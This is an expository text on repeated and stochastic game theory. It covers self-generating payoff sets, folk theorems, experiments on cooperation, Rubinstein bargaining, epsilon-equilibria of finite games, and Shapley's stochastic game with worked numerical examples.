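There are infinitely many possible strategies, so checking machines one at a time cannot show what all the equilibria have in common. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, solved this by working with payoffs instead of strategies. They treated the continuation payoffs as a pair of promises w = (w₁, w₂), which may depend on the players' current actions, and asked which promises the players could keep.

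The 1990 paper covers games in which players see only imperfect signals of each other's actions. Abreu and Sannikov (2014), in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with perfect monitoring*, set out the simpler version for players who see everything. Take any set W of payoff pairs that might be available as promises. A pair v is *generated* by W if there are an action pair a for today and a promise w in W that meet two conditions:

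adding up: v = (1−δ) × (today's payoffs from a) + δw

enforceability: δ(wᵢ − Pᵢ) ≥ (1−δ)hᵢ for each player i.

Here hᵢ is the most that player i could gain today by deviating from a, and Pᵢ is player i's lowest payoff in W, which serves as the punishment. The second condition requires the loss of the promised payoff to outweigh the gain from deviating.

B(W) contains all the payoff pairs that W generates. Abreu and Sannikov let the players observe a public random draw, such as a coin toss, before they act, so B(W) also includes every average of these pairs. A set W is *self-generating* if B(W) contains all of W, so that each payoff pair in W relies only on promised payoffs that are also in W.

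Every payoff in a bounded self-generating set W is an equilibrium payoff. Any v in W comes with an action pair for today and a promise in W, which has its own action pair and promise, and so on for ever. If player i deviates, play moves to the payoff pair in W that is worst for player i and continues from there in the same way. These rules specify what to do after every history. After T periods, the part of v that still depends on promises is at most δ^T times a bounded number, which shrinks to zero as T grows, so the players receive v. Enforceability rules out profitable single deviations, and with discounting this rules out longer ones too.

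The set of promised payoffs must be bounded, or players could keep meeting each promise with a larger one for ever. With δ = 0.6, one could seem to give each player 10 by having both defect today and promising 16 tomorrow, then 26 the day after, and so on. The same error produced Ann's values in the cry-wolf section, where the reward was always one day away.

Conversely, after any history of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the continuation payoffs are themselves equilibrium payoffs, so the set V* of all equilibrium payoffs generates itself. V* is therefore the largest bounded self-generating set, a greatest fixed point like those that Ghani and colleagues use for strategies. Self-generation alone does not identify V*, because the set {(1,1)}, which contains only the payoffs from permanent defection, also generates itself.

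One can find V* from above by applying B repeatedly, starting with W⁰, the set of all average payoffs that the stage game can produce. B is monotone, meaning that a larger set of promises generates every payoff that a smaller set within it does. Each round removes the payoffs that depend on promises removed in the round before, and the sets shrink towards V*.

### A set that passes and a set that fails

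With δ = 0.6, the set {(2,2), (1,1)} generates itself. Mutual defection today and a promise of (1,1) give (1,1), and no one gains by deviating. Mutual cooperation today and a promise of (2,2) give (2,2). A player who defects instead gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, less than the 2 from cooperating. Both pairs are therefore equilibrium payoffs.

With δ = 0.4, the defector gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, which is more than 2, so the set fails. A larger set might contain better promises, so this does not yet rule out cooperation. But in this game cooperating always gives a player 1 less today than defecting, and no equilibrium can give a player less than 1, since a player can always defect. Enforceability therefore requires that anyone who cooperates today be promised at least 1/δ.

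When δ is below 1/2, a player will cooperate only if promised a payoff above 2. If both cooperated, their promises would have to total more than 4, but the players can never get more than 4 between them. They therefore never both cooperate, so their payoffs total at most 3 in any period. If only one cooperated, that player would need a promise above 2 and the other would need at least 1, which together exceed the 3 available. So both players defect in every period.

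At δ = 0.6, by contrast, the method finds many equilibrium payoffs besides those from constant cooperation. For example, if player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects today, and both cooperate from tomorrow, they get 1.2 and 2.4. Player 1 accepts this because refusing would give only 1. With public coin tosses, V* contains every feasible pair that gives each player at least 1, which is the region with corners (1,1), (2,2), (2.5,1) and (1,2.5). The same calculation works at any δ from 1/2 upwards, so the set of equilibrium payoffs jumps from a single point to the whole region at δ = 1/2.

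### The folk theorem

The folk theorem generalises this result. A payoff vector is feasible if it is an average of stage-game payoffs. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest level to which the others can hold that player, which is 1 in the dilemma. The version that Fudenberg and Maskin proved in 1986 applies to every feasible vector that gives each player strictly more than their minmax payoff. For each such vector, there is some δ̲ < 1 such that the vector is the average payoff of a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever δ is above δ̲. The theorem requires that players observe each other's actions. With three or more players, it also requires a condition ensuring that the group can reward or punish each player separately.

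Friedman's older and simpler version covers only payoffs above those of the stage-game Nash equilibrium used as the punishment. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) proves a slightly stronger version, in which each player is punished with the Nash equilibrium that is worst for them. Threats harsher than a Nash equilibrium complicate the proof because, as *Test-then-Punish* (2026) notes, the punishers need a reason to carry them out. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by punishing for a limited time and then rewarding the punishers. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Nash and minmax payoffs are both 1, so Friedman's version is enough.

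The theorem is hard to use for prediction because it allows patient players to cooperate always, never, or only in some rounds. The economist Jean Tirole called this multiplicity "an embarrassment of riches", and Fudenberg and Maskin complained in 1993 that the theory makes no sharp predictions. Many economists have responded by assuming that players settle on an equilibrium where no other equilibrium would make everyone better off, but nothing in the theorem justifies that assumption. The theory does predict that players won't cooperate when δ is too low.

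Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) raise a further difficulty in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*: an equilibrium may work only if the players know the exact discount factor. They therefore study strategies that remain in equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor. When players observe each other's actions, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma meets this requirement, because a patient player strictly prefers to cooperate and the exact value of δ does not matter. Under the same condition, a folk theorem also holds for other games, with a modified minmax payoff.

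Imperfect observation changes the result. In one example, two firms see only whether the market price is high. The price is high with probability 0.9 if both restrict output, 0.8 if one cheats and 0.1 if both cheat. Cheating therefore lowers the chance of a high price by only 0.1 if the other firm cooperates, but by 0.7 if the other firm also cheats. The firms can detect cheating better if they sometimes cheat at random, and this raises their best equal payoff from 1 to about 1.04. But a firm randomises only if it is exactly indifferent between cheating and cooperating, and promised payoffs that keep it indifferent at one δ fail at another. If each firm instead sees its own private signal, and the signals are independent given the actions, the only equilibrium outcome that survives in the prisoner's dilemma is permanent defection. The 1990 method is of limited use for such questions because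 its operator B depends on δ.

### Computing the payoff set

For larger games, applying B by hand is impractical, and even a computer has difficulty because the number of corners of the set can multiply with every round. Abreu and Sannikov found that at each corner of V*, either the players repeat one action pair forever or at least one player is exactly indifferent between obeying and deviating. In the dilemma at δ = 0.6, the corners (2,2) and (1,1) come from repetition. At the corner (1,2.5), player 1 cooperates while player 2 defects, and player 1 is indifferent because defecting would also give a payoff of 1.

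Their algorithm therefore keeps at most four points per action pair in each round. They prove that it still converges to V*, and that V* has at most three corners per action pair. On a game between two firms with 15 output levels each, it took 0.34 seconds. An earlier program by Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin took almost seven minutes at the same precision, but the programs were written in different languages, so the comparison is rough.

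Good equilibria can be complicated. In a smaller example with three output levels and δ = 0.3, the firms can reach the best payoffs only by moving among three action pairs, partly at random. Firm 1's worst equilibrium payoff is above its minmax payoff, because firm 2 would not carry out a harsher punishment.

A game with several states has one payoff set for each state, and payoffs promised for tomorrow must come from the set for the state that occurs then. Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov (2020), in *Algorithms for Stochastic Games With Perfect Monitoring*, extend the approach to such games and provide software. They show that with more than two players the payoff sets may have infinitely many corners. For the limit as δ tends to 1, Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2011), in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games*, give an algorithm and conditions for a folk theorem, provided that the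 limiting payoff set does not depend on the initial state.

Recent work studies how hard the computation is. Gan and Majumdar (2025), in *Value-Set Iteration*, add a coordinator who privately recommends an action to each player in every period, and look for the equilibrium that is best for the coordinator. Like Abreu and Sannikov, they start with sets of values that are too large and shrink them. They rely on monotonicity to reach the greatest fixed point because repeatedly applying their operator does not pull all estimates towards a single answer, as repeated updating does in an ordinary one-person problem.

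Gan and Majumdar show that finding the best stationary equilibrium is computationally intractable, even though stationary strategies are simpler than history-dependent ones. Their method, which allows actions to depend on history, runs in polynomial time when the number of players, the discount factor and the degree of accuracy are fixed. The result has to be approximate in two ways: its value may fall slightly short of the best, and players may have a slight incentive to disobey. If players must have no incentive to disobey, even getting within a constant factor of the best value is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method.

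*On Conservative Stable Standard of Behavior and Perfect Coalitional Equilibrium* (2026) applies self-generation to sets of entire paths of play instead of sets of payoffs, and considers deviations by groups. A path stays in the set if, for every group and every joint deviation, the set contains punishments that leave at least one member of the group no better off.

### Endless games in the laboratory

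Experimenters cannot make people play for ever, but they can treat δ as the probability, known to the participants, that the game continues after each round. Roth and Murnighan introduced this random termination rule in 1978, and it is still standard. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people play the dilemma against an AI opponent, and each game continues with probability 0.8 after every round.

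Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 studies with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices, some of them from one-shot games. The participants played several games in a row, and the continuation probability had a larger effect on cooperation in later games. Roth and Murnighan had each person play a single game per treatment and found that first-round cooperation rose only from 19 to 36 per cent when the continuation probability rose from 0.105 to 0.895. For the same payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates imply a rise from 49 to 62 per cent in a person's first game, but from 20 to 81 per cent in the fifteenth.

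The results fit the theory's one firm prediction fairly well. By the seventh game, 14 per cent of participants cooperated in the first round when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and 49 per cent did when it could. The prospect of further rounds also seems to matter apart from the expected number of rounds. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found significantly less cooperation in control games of known, fixed length than in randomly ending games of the same expected length.

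But the threshold g/(1+g) does not predict well how many people will cooperate. With δ = 0.875, 86 per cent cooperated when g and ℓ were both 1/3, but only about a third did when g was 1/2 and ℓ was 3.5, although δ is well above the threshold in both games. The difference comes mainly from ℓ, the loss from cooperating with someone who defects. The threshold does not depend on ℓ because it is derived by assuming that the other player uses grim trigger, which a participant cannot know.

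Suppose instead that a player thinks the other is equally likely to use grim trigger or always defect. In the game with payoffs 2, 1, 3 and 0, the average payoffs are

grim trigger: ½ × 2 + ½ × δ = 1 + δ/2

always defect: ½ × (3 − 2δ) + ½ × 1 = 2 − δ.

Against an opponent equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, grim trigger does at least as well as always defecting only if δ is at least 2/3. Game theorists say that cooperation becomes risk dominant at this point. At δ = 0.6, cooperation is an equilibrium, but always defecting has an expected payoff of 1.4 and grim trigger only 1.3. For grim trigger to be worth choosing at that δ, a player would need to be at least two-thirds sure that the opponent is also playing it, compared with one-third at δ = 0.75 and one-ninth at δ = 0.9.

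The risk-dominance threshold fits the data better. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games. Above the risk-dominance threshold, cooperation rose as people needed less confidence in their partner's cooperation to justify cooperating themselves, though many still defected. Participants also learned from earlier games. They were 12 percentage points more likely to open the next game with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, though the new partner was usually someone else.

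To find out which strategies people use, researchers compare each person's choices with those that a list of automata would make, allow for occasional mistakes, and estimate how common each automaton is. Three account for most of the data: always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat. In one treatment with this game's payoffs (up to rescaling) and δ = 0.75, the estimated shares were 40 per cent for tit-for-tat, 30 for always defect and 21 for grim trigger, although only 22 people took part. So people support cooperation with punishment, as the theory requires, but the most common strategy, tit-for-tat, calls for a punishment that a rational player in this game would rather not carry out.

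Random termination has its own weaknesses. Participants know that no experiment can last for years, and they may not believe the stated probability exactly. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore trust comparisons between treatments more than tests of an exact threshold. A randomly ending game may also be too short to reveal much.

Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, compared the standard rule with three alternatives, using 192 participants and a discount factor of 0.75 throughout. One alternative has four certain rounds in which payoffs shrink by a quarter each time, followed by random termination. In the block version, people play four rounds at a time and learn only afterwards whether the game had already ended, in which case the later rounds do not count. The last alternative has four discounted rounds and then a single game whose two actions carry the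 future payoffs of grim trigger and always defect. Everyone first played 12 games in which cooperation could be an equilibrium (threshold 0.29), then six with a lower reward for cooperation, which raised the threshold to 0.86. First-round cooperation rates were:

| Rule | Threshold 0.29 | Threshold 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| Random termination | 75% | 20% |
| Discounting, then random termination | 53% | 25% |
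| Random termination in blocks | 61% | 18% |
| Discounting, then a single final game | 68% | 18% |

Cooperation dropped sharply under all four rules, but the last rule did not reproduce an endless game. With experience, people chose their action in the final game without regard to what their partner had done before. The final game therefore gave no one a reason to cooperate earlier, and cooperation fell over the first four rounds. Replacing the rest of an endless game with its promised payoffs can enforce cooperation only if people make those payoffs depend on past behaviour.

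The two rules at the top of the table are equivalent in theory for players who do not mind risk, because impatience and the risk of an early end enter the formula for δ in the same way. But the participants treated them differently. With discounting first, games lasted seven rounds on average instead of four, and people cooperated less at the start. An estimated 26 per cent of people always defected, compared with 14 per cent under the other rule, and 10 per cent used grim trigger, compared with 32. More people opened with a defection and then copied their partner, which kept cooperation steadier within each game.

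## Alternating-offers bargaining: an endless game as the limit of finite ones

Two people who bargain can end their game by agreeing, unlike the players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, who have no way to end theirs. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) studies the standard example. Player 1 proposes how to divide a cake of size 1, and player 2 accepts or rejects. After a rejection, player 2 makes a proposal in the next period, and the two take turns until one of them accepts, which ends the game. A share x agreed in period t is worth δ^t x, and if the players never agree, both get 0.

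The repeating block of this game is two offers long, because after two rejections player 1 proposes again in exactly the situation of the first period. One can also treat each offer as a stage and let the state record whose turn it is. Ray (2006) remarks in *Binding Agreements I* that the game looks repeated but formally is not.

Any division can be the outcome of a Nash equilibrium. For example, suppose both players always propose 0.8 for player 1 and 0.2 for player 2, and each rejects anything less than their own share. Neither gains by changing strategy alone. But these strategies are not subgame perfect. With δ = 0.9, player 1 expects 0.8 tomorrow and so should accept anything above 0.72 today, but under this strategy player 1 rejects 0.75.

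### Working back from a deadline

Suppose the players have time for only n offers and get nothing if the responder rejects the last one. With one offer, the proposer demands the whole cake, and the responder, who has nothing to lose, accepts. With two offers, the responder can reject and take the whole cake next period, which is worth 0.9 today, so the first proposer must offer 0.9 and keeps 0.1. With three offers, a responder who rejects will keep only 0.1 next period, worth 0.09 today, so the first proposer keeps 0.91. If x_n is the first proposer's share with n offers, then

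x_n = 1 − δ x_{n−1}, starting from x_1 = 1,

which gives

x_n = (1 − (−δ)^n)/(1+δ).

| Offers allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 50 | 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposer's share | 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.181 | 0.343 | 0.691 | 0.524 | 0.529 |

The first proposer's share swings as n grows because whoever makes the last offer has the advantage, and the first proposer makes it only when n is odd. Each extra offer multiplies the swing by δ = 0.9, so the share converges to 1/(1+δ), about 0.526. From 38 offers on, it stays within 0.01 of that limit. Without discounting, it would alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

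Ingolf Ståhl was the first to study alternating offers, using backward induction in games with a deadline. For endless games, he assumed that the players' time preferences change so that, at some period, one of them would rather yield than continue, whatever might happen next. Backward induction can start from that period, which Rubinstein's model lacks.

### Why the endless game has only one outcome

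The limit of the finite solutions is an equilibrium of the endless game, and *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Shaked and Sutton, 1984) gives a short proof that it is the only one.

Let M be the highest payoff that a proposer gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and m the lowest. A responder who rejects becomes the next proposer and gets at most M, which is worth δM today. The responder therefore accepts anything above δM, and the proposer can secure almost all of the rest:

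m ≥ 1 − δM.

A responder who rejects will also get at least m next period, and so never accepts less than δm. A proposer who reaches agreement today therefore gets at most 1 − δm. Making an offer that fails is worse, since it leaves the proposer at most 1 − m, a period late. So

M ≤ 1 − δm.

Substituting each inequality into the other gives m ≥ 1/(1+δ) and M ≤ 1/(1+δ), so the two are equal.

The argument is closely related to the finite games. With δ = 0.9, we know at first only that M is at most 1. So m is at least 0.1, so M is at most 0.91, so m is at least 0.181, and so on through the numbers in the table. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a general version, in which the cake may shrink in any way over time. Each truncated game yields a set that contains every equilibrium payoff of the endless game. These sets are nested, and only the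 equilibrium payoffs belong to all of them.

In equilibrium, the proposer always offers δ/(1+δ), about 0.474, and the responder accepts any offer of at least that much. These strategies are stationary, but the proof does not assume stationarity, so Rubinstein's own objection to that assumption does not affect the result.

When the players differ in patience, player 1 gets a share of (1−δ₂)/(1−δ₁δ₂). This is 0.71 when δ₁ = 0.9 and δ₂ = 0.8, and swapping the two discount factors gives 0.36. The advantage of going first disappears as the time between offers shrinks, so equally patient players approach an even split.

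The equilibrium's uniqueness depends on players being able to raise offers by very small amounts. Binmore and colleagues note that if the players divide a dollar in whole cents and δ is above 0.99, subgame-perfect equilibria can produce any division. A period's delay then costs a player less than a cent, so the player gains by rejecting an offer that is one cent short.

Rubinstein also considered players who do not discount but pay a fixed cost for each period of delay. If player 1's cost is 0.1 and player 2's is 0.2, backward induction gives player 1, who proposes first, 0.2 of the cake when there are two offers, 0.3 when there are four, and all of it when there are seventeen or more. Player 1 also gets the whole cake in the endless game. If both costs equal c, the first proposer's share alternates between 1 and c as offers are added, however distant the deadline. (The finite-horizon strategies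 of the saver in a later section also fail to converge.) The endless game with equal costs has many equilibria, and when c is at most 1/3, the players reach agreement only after a delay in some of them.

### Three players who must all agree

With three players, even ordinary discounting does not guarantee a unique outcome. Binmore and colleagues report an example of Shaked's in which the players propose divisions of a cake in a fixed rotation, and the other two respond one after the other. If either rejects, the next player in the rotation proposes in the next period. When δ is at least 1/2, every division of the cake, including one that gives everything to a single player, is the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium.

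In this construction, the players share an expectation about the division, which at first is the division that the equilibrium is meant to support. Every proposer proposes it, and responders accept any share worth at least as much to them as their expected share next period. If a proposer asks for more than the expected share, the other two shares add up to less than 1, so at least one of them is below 1/2. The players then expect the player offered that small share to receive the whole cake next period. This is worth δ to that player today, which is more than the share on offer, so the player rejects the offer and the proposer gets nothing.

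For example, suppose δ = 0.9 and the players expect player 1 to get only 0.1. Player 1 instead proposes to keep 0.4 and give the others 0.3 each. Player 2 now expects to get the whole cake in the next round, which is worth 0.9 today, and so rejects the 0.3. The other players let player 2 have the whole cake, because anyone who tried to keep a slice would set off the same response.

With two players, a greedy proposer could defeat this scheme by offering the only responder slightly more than δ, but a proposer facing two responders cannot offer both of them more than 1/2. Ray analyses an n-player version in which the first player to reject a proposal makes the next one. His construction needs δ > 1/(n−1), which is impossible when n is 2. The punishments can also support wasteful outcomes.

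Shaked's game has only one equilibrium division when strategies are stationary. If the current proposer gets x, the next proposer could get x by waiting one period, so must get δx now. The third player would have to wait two periods, so gets δ²x. The shares are in the ratio 1 : δ : δ², or about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 when δ = 0.9. In Ray's version, either responder can become the next proposer by rejecting, so the ratio is 1 : δ : δ.

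Games with a deadline lead to the same division as the number of offers allowed grows. Backward induction again gives one outcome for each number of offers. With δ = 0.9, the first proposer's share in Shaked's game is 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.829 and 0.173 for one to five offers, and it approaches 0.37 as more are allowed. The finite games therefore lead to only one of the endless game's many equilibria.

### The limit theorem

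The other equilibria reappear if we accept approximate equilibria of the finite games. Fudenberg and Levine proved in 1983 that, under continuity at infinity, a strategy profile σ is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the endless game exactly when it is the limit of ε-equilibria of truncated games, with ε going to zero as the truncation date T goes to infinity. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) discusses the theorem for games with finitely many actions at each point. In these games, "limit" means that, after every history, the probability of each action approaches its probability under σ. In Fudenberg and Levine's ε-equilibria, no player can gain more than ε by deviating after any history, where the gain is discounted back to the start of the game.

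Take a subgame-perfect equilibrium σ of the endless game and cut the game off after stage T. Let w(T) be the most by which play after T can change anyone's payoff. The cut changes a player's payoff by at most w(T), whether the player follows σ or deviates. No deviation was profitable in the endless game, so none can gain more than 2w(T) in the truncated one. σ is therefore an ε-equilibrium of the truncated game with ε = 2w(T), which shrinks to zero as T grows because the game is continuous at infinity. This is why Shaked's strategies remain an approximate equilibrium in a long finite game, even though their threats fail near the deadline.

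For the converse, suppose that ε-equilibria σ(n) of longer and longer truncated games converge to σ, but that some player could gain γ by deviating from σ after some history. By continuity, play after some date hardly affects payoffs. With finitely many actions, only finitely many histories come before that date, so for large n the players behave almost the same under σ(n) as under σ after every one of them. Replacing σ with σ(n) then changes the payoffs from following the prescribed strategy and from deviating by less than γ/4 each, so the deviation still gains more than γ/2. This is impossible once ε(n) plus the small amount that play after the truncation date can add is below γ/2.

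The theorem also yields the existence result that He and Sun credit to Fudenberg and Levine. Reinhard Selten showed in 1965 that games with finitely many stages and actions have subgame-perfect equilibria. If we take one such equilibrium from the game truncated at each date, some sequence of them converges, and its limit is an equilibrium of the endless game.

The argument can fail without continuity, as in a one-player game from Mailath and colleagues. Stopping in period t is worth 1 − δ^{2t} at the start, and never stopping is worth 0. Stopping late enough is within ε of optimal, and a smaller ε requires a longer wait. In the limit as ε goes to 0, the player never stops and gets 0, and the game has no exact equilibrium.

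*Subgame-perfect ε-equilibria in perfect information games with sigma-discrete discontinuities* (Flesch and Predtetchinski, 2015) shows that approximate equilibria can exist even when payoffs are discontinuous. If players see all earlier moves, have countably many actions, and receive bounded payoffs that are discontinuous at only countably many plays, then an ε-equilibrium exists for every ε > 0.

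### The dilemma with a known last round

The finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma shows most clearly why the theorem needs ε. In the last round, both players defect, because defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 and no round follows. Nothing they do in the round before can change this, so they defect there as well, and so on back to the first round. Defecting in every round is therefore the only exact subgame-perfect equilibrium for any finite number of rounds, although patient players can sustain cooperation in the endless game.

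Suppose both players use grim trigger with δ = 0.9 in a game of 45 rounds. Each player's best deviation is to defect in the last round, which brings an extra 1 in that round. Discounted to the first round, the gain is 0.9^44, or just under 0.01, so grim trigger is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01. In a longer game, a smaller ε is enough. The economist Roy Radner used ε-equilibria in 1980 to show that firms might collude in a market with a long but finite life.

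Mailath and colleagues object to measuring the gain from the start of play. A player who reaches round 45 can get 3 instead of 2, and has no reason to forgo the extra 1 just because it looked small 44 rounds earlier. The discounted version of Bob's game has the same problem. If Bob plans to continue for 44 days and then stop, his plan is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01, yet on the day he stops he gives up 1 and gets nothing in return.

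They propose *contemporaneous* ε-equilibria, which measure each gain at the moment of the deviation. In the finite dilemma, this leaves only permanent defection for any ε below 1. They show that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of a game with nearly the same payoffs is a contemporaneous ε-equilibrium of the original game, so the concept is useful to an analyst who knows the payoffs only roughly. But it cannot replace the older definition in the limit theorem, because although limits of contemporaneous ε-equilibria are still subgame perfect, those from the finite dilemma never give cooperation in the endless game. Their objection is strong if ε-equilibrium is supposed to describe how people behave near a known end. It matters less if ε-equilibrium is used to find the equilibria of an endless game, because the last round comes later and later as the finite games get longer.

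Radner also proposed a definition in which players judge a deviation by its effect on their average payoff over the remaining rounds. In a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma, two players could then cooperate for the first 900 rounds and defect afterwards. A player who defected in round 900 would gain 1, or less than 0.01 per remaining round. Cooperation breaks down well before the end because the same gain, averaged over fewer rounds, becomes large enough to matter.

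The unravelling also depends on the stage game having only one Nash equilibrium. Suppose we add a third action, "quarrel", to the dilemma. If both players quarrel, each gets −1, and if only one does, each gets −2. Mutual quarrelling is a second Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches to another action while the other quarrels gets −2 instead of −1. In a game of two rounds, the players can cooperate in the first and promise to defect in the second if both cooperated, and to quarrel otherwise. A player who defects in the first round gains 1, but in the second round gets −1 from mutual quarrelling instead of 1 from mutual defection. When δ = 0.9, that loss of 2 is worth 1.8 in the first round, which is more than the gain from defecting. Both promises are credible because mutual defection and mutual quarrelling are both Nash equilibria of the last round.

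Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna generalised this in 1985. Their result applies when every player has at least two different Nash equilibrium payoffs in the stage game and the players can reward and punish one another separately. Exact equilibria of long finite games can then approximate any feasible average payoffs above the minmax level, so a known last round makes little difference to the average payoffs that players can reach.

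### The chain store and the centipede

Backward induction also famously conflicts with common sense in two other games. In Selten's chain-store game, a chain has a branch in each of T cities. In one city after another, a local shopkeeper decides whether to open a competing store, and the chain responds to each new store either peacefully or with a price war. The chain prefers no entry to peace, and peace to a price war. The local prefers entering peacefully to staying out, and staying out to a price war. In the last city the chain has no one left to deter, so it responds peacefully and the local enters. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier city, so all T locals enter. Most people would expect the chain to fight the first few and scare off the rest.

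In Robert Rosenthal's centipede game, two players can each continue or quit. *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon* (Sakahara and Sato, 2025) uses a version in which each round adds 2 to both players' totals if both continue. Player 1 moves first in each round, and quitting leaves both totals unchanged. If player 1 continues and player 2 quits, player 2 gains 3 and player 1 loses 1. Player 2 therefore does better to quit at the last move. Player 1 anticipates this and quits just before, and by backward induction player 1 quits at the first move. Both get 0, though they would each have 200 after continuing for 100 rounds.

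Sakahara and Sato argue that the problem comes from the ordinary number system, in which a billion and a billion plus one are different even though people cannot tell them apart. They use Petr Vopěnka's alternative set theory, which contains "huge" numbers larger than anyone could count to. Their games have a huge number of rounds, τ, but there is still a last round. At the last move of the centipede game, player 2 chooses between totals of 2τ and 2τ + 1. Both count as infinite and are treated as equal, so player 2 has no reason to quit. Always continuing is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium, as is quitting at once.

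In the chain-store game, payoffs are averages, and two moments count as the same if the time between them is a negligible fraction of the whole game. A price war in one city therefore has no noticeable effect on the chain's average payoff. In one equilibrium, the chain would fight every entrant, so all the local firms stay out.

Besides the unfamiliar mathematics, these results have a considerable drawback. Cooperation in the centipede game requires players to add up their payoffs without discounting. If the discount factor is any ordinary fraction below 1, the totals become finite, a gain of 1 matters again, and the players quit at once. They also quit at once if they compare two streams of payoffs by adding up the differences between them, because a difference of 1 then counts however large the totals are.

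The level of the payoffs also matters. In one of Sakahara and Sato's prisoner's dilemmas, mutual silence gives each player 3 a round and can last the whole game, because both totals are infinite and neither player can improve on that. If we subtract 4 from every payoff, mutual silence gives each player an infinite loss, and a player does better by confessing. In standard theory, the subtraction changes nothing, because it lowers every total by the same amount.

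Average payoffs also make backward induction unreliable, because many steps that each have no noticeable effect can add up to a large difference. The chain can reconsider its response only after a noticeable share of the game has passed, not in every city. Almost any ending of the centipede game becomes an equilibrium, so the theory explains why players might continue but does not predict when they will stop.

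Sakahara and Sato cite experiments in which people continue in centipede games. But laboratory versions are short and the sums are small, so an inability to tell huge totals apart is unlikely to be the reason. The two new outcomes, always continuing and always fighting, also arise with ordinary numbers, as ε-equilibria of long but finite games. If we divide all payoffs by the number of rounds, player 2 gains only 0.01 by quitting at the last move of a 100-round centipede game. In a chain-store game with 100 cities, the chain gains only a hundredth of what a price war costs by making peace with one entrant. Since there is no discounting, the gain is the same whether we measure it at the start or at the time of the deviation. Both approaches must assume that players ignore a gain that is small compared with the total.

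## Shapley's stochastic game: stationary equilibrium with finitely many states

In the bargaining game, the state records only whose turn it is, and turns alternate until the players agree. In a fishery or a market, what the players do today also affects which game they play tomorrow. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the standard model for such situations in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille (2015) describe it as the first general model of a dynamic game.

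Shapley's game has two players, and whatever one wins the other loses. There are finitely many states and actions. Shapley used no discount factor, but assumed that play stops with some positive probability after every stage, whatever the players do. If this probability is never below s, and no stage payoff is larger than M in size, the expected total is at most

M + (1−s)M + (1−s)²M + … = M/s,

as the lecture notes *Shapley’s Stochastic Games* point out. A constant stopping probability of 1−δ gives the discounted model, so we can use δ from here on.

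### Why the value exists

A one-shot game of this kind, with finitely many actions, always has a value. The value is the average payoff that player 1 can guarantee by randomising well, and player 2 can hold player 1 to that same average. Shapley extended this result from one stage to endlessly many.

Suppose we guess what each state s is worth to player 1 and list the guesses as v, with entries v(s). Each state then has an auxiliary one-shot game, with the guesses in v as the continuation payoffs. Let (Tv)(s) be the value of the game for state s. The operator T turns one list of guesses into another, and we want a list that T leaves unchanged.

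T is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two lists closer together. To see this, first change every entry of a one-shot game by at most c. Player 1 can keep the old optimal mixture and lose at most c, and player 2 can do the same, so the value changes by at most c. Now take two lists v and w whose largest difference is d. They enter the auxiliary games only as discounted averages, so the entries of those games differ by at most δd. Therefore

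largest difference between Tv and Tw ≤ δ × largest difference between v and w.

If we apply T repeatedly to any list, each step changes the list by at most δ times as much as the step before. The lists therefore converge to a limit V with TV = V. V is the only such list, because the difference between any two would be at most δ times itself and so must be zero.

To show that V is the value of the endless game, let player 1 use an optimal mixture for the auxiliary game built from V in every state. Whatever player 2 does in state s, player 1's expected payoff today plus δ times the expected V of tomorrow's state is at least V(s). The same holds on every later day, so after n days the expected discounted payoffs so far, plus δⁿ times the expected V of the state reached, total at least V(s). The last term vanishes as n grows, so player 1 secures V(s), even against an opponent who uses the entire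 history. Player 2 can hold player 1 to V(s) in the same way. Both strategies are stationary and optimal from every state.

If the initial list is all zeros, the nth list gives the values of the truncated game with n stages. So in zero-sum games, the values of the finite games always converge to the value of the endless game, and proving this does not require ε-equilibria.

### A game with an irrational value

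In this example, two players choose A or B at the same time. If both choose A, player 2 pays 2 to player 1 and play ends. If both choose B, player 2 pays 1 to player 1 and play ends. If their choices differ, no one pays and they face the same choice in the next period. The discount factor is 0.5.

If the live state is worth v, the auxiliary one-shot game is:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
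|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 2 | v/2 |
| Player 1 chooses B | v/2 | 1 |

For any v below 2, both players randomise and the value of this game is

Tv = (2 − v²/4)/(3 − v).

Starting from v = 0, we get the values of the truncated games, together with the probability that each player chooses A in the first period:

| Periods allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to player 1 | 0.667 | 0.810 | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.845 |
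| Probability of A | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.268 |

The contraction argument shows that the error at least halves with each step. Near the limit, the error falls by a factor of about five, because the players mismatch only 39 per cent of the time and discount what follows a mismatch by half.

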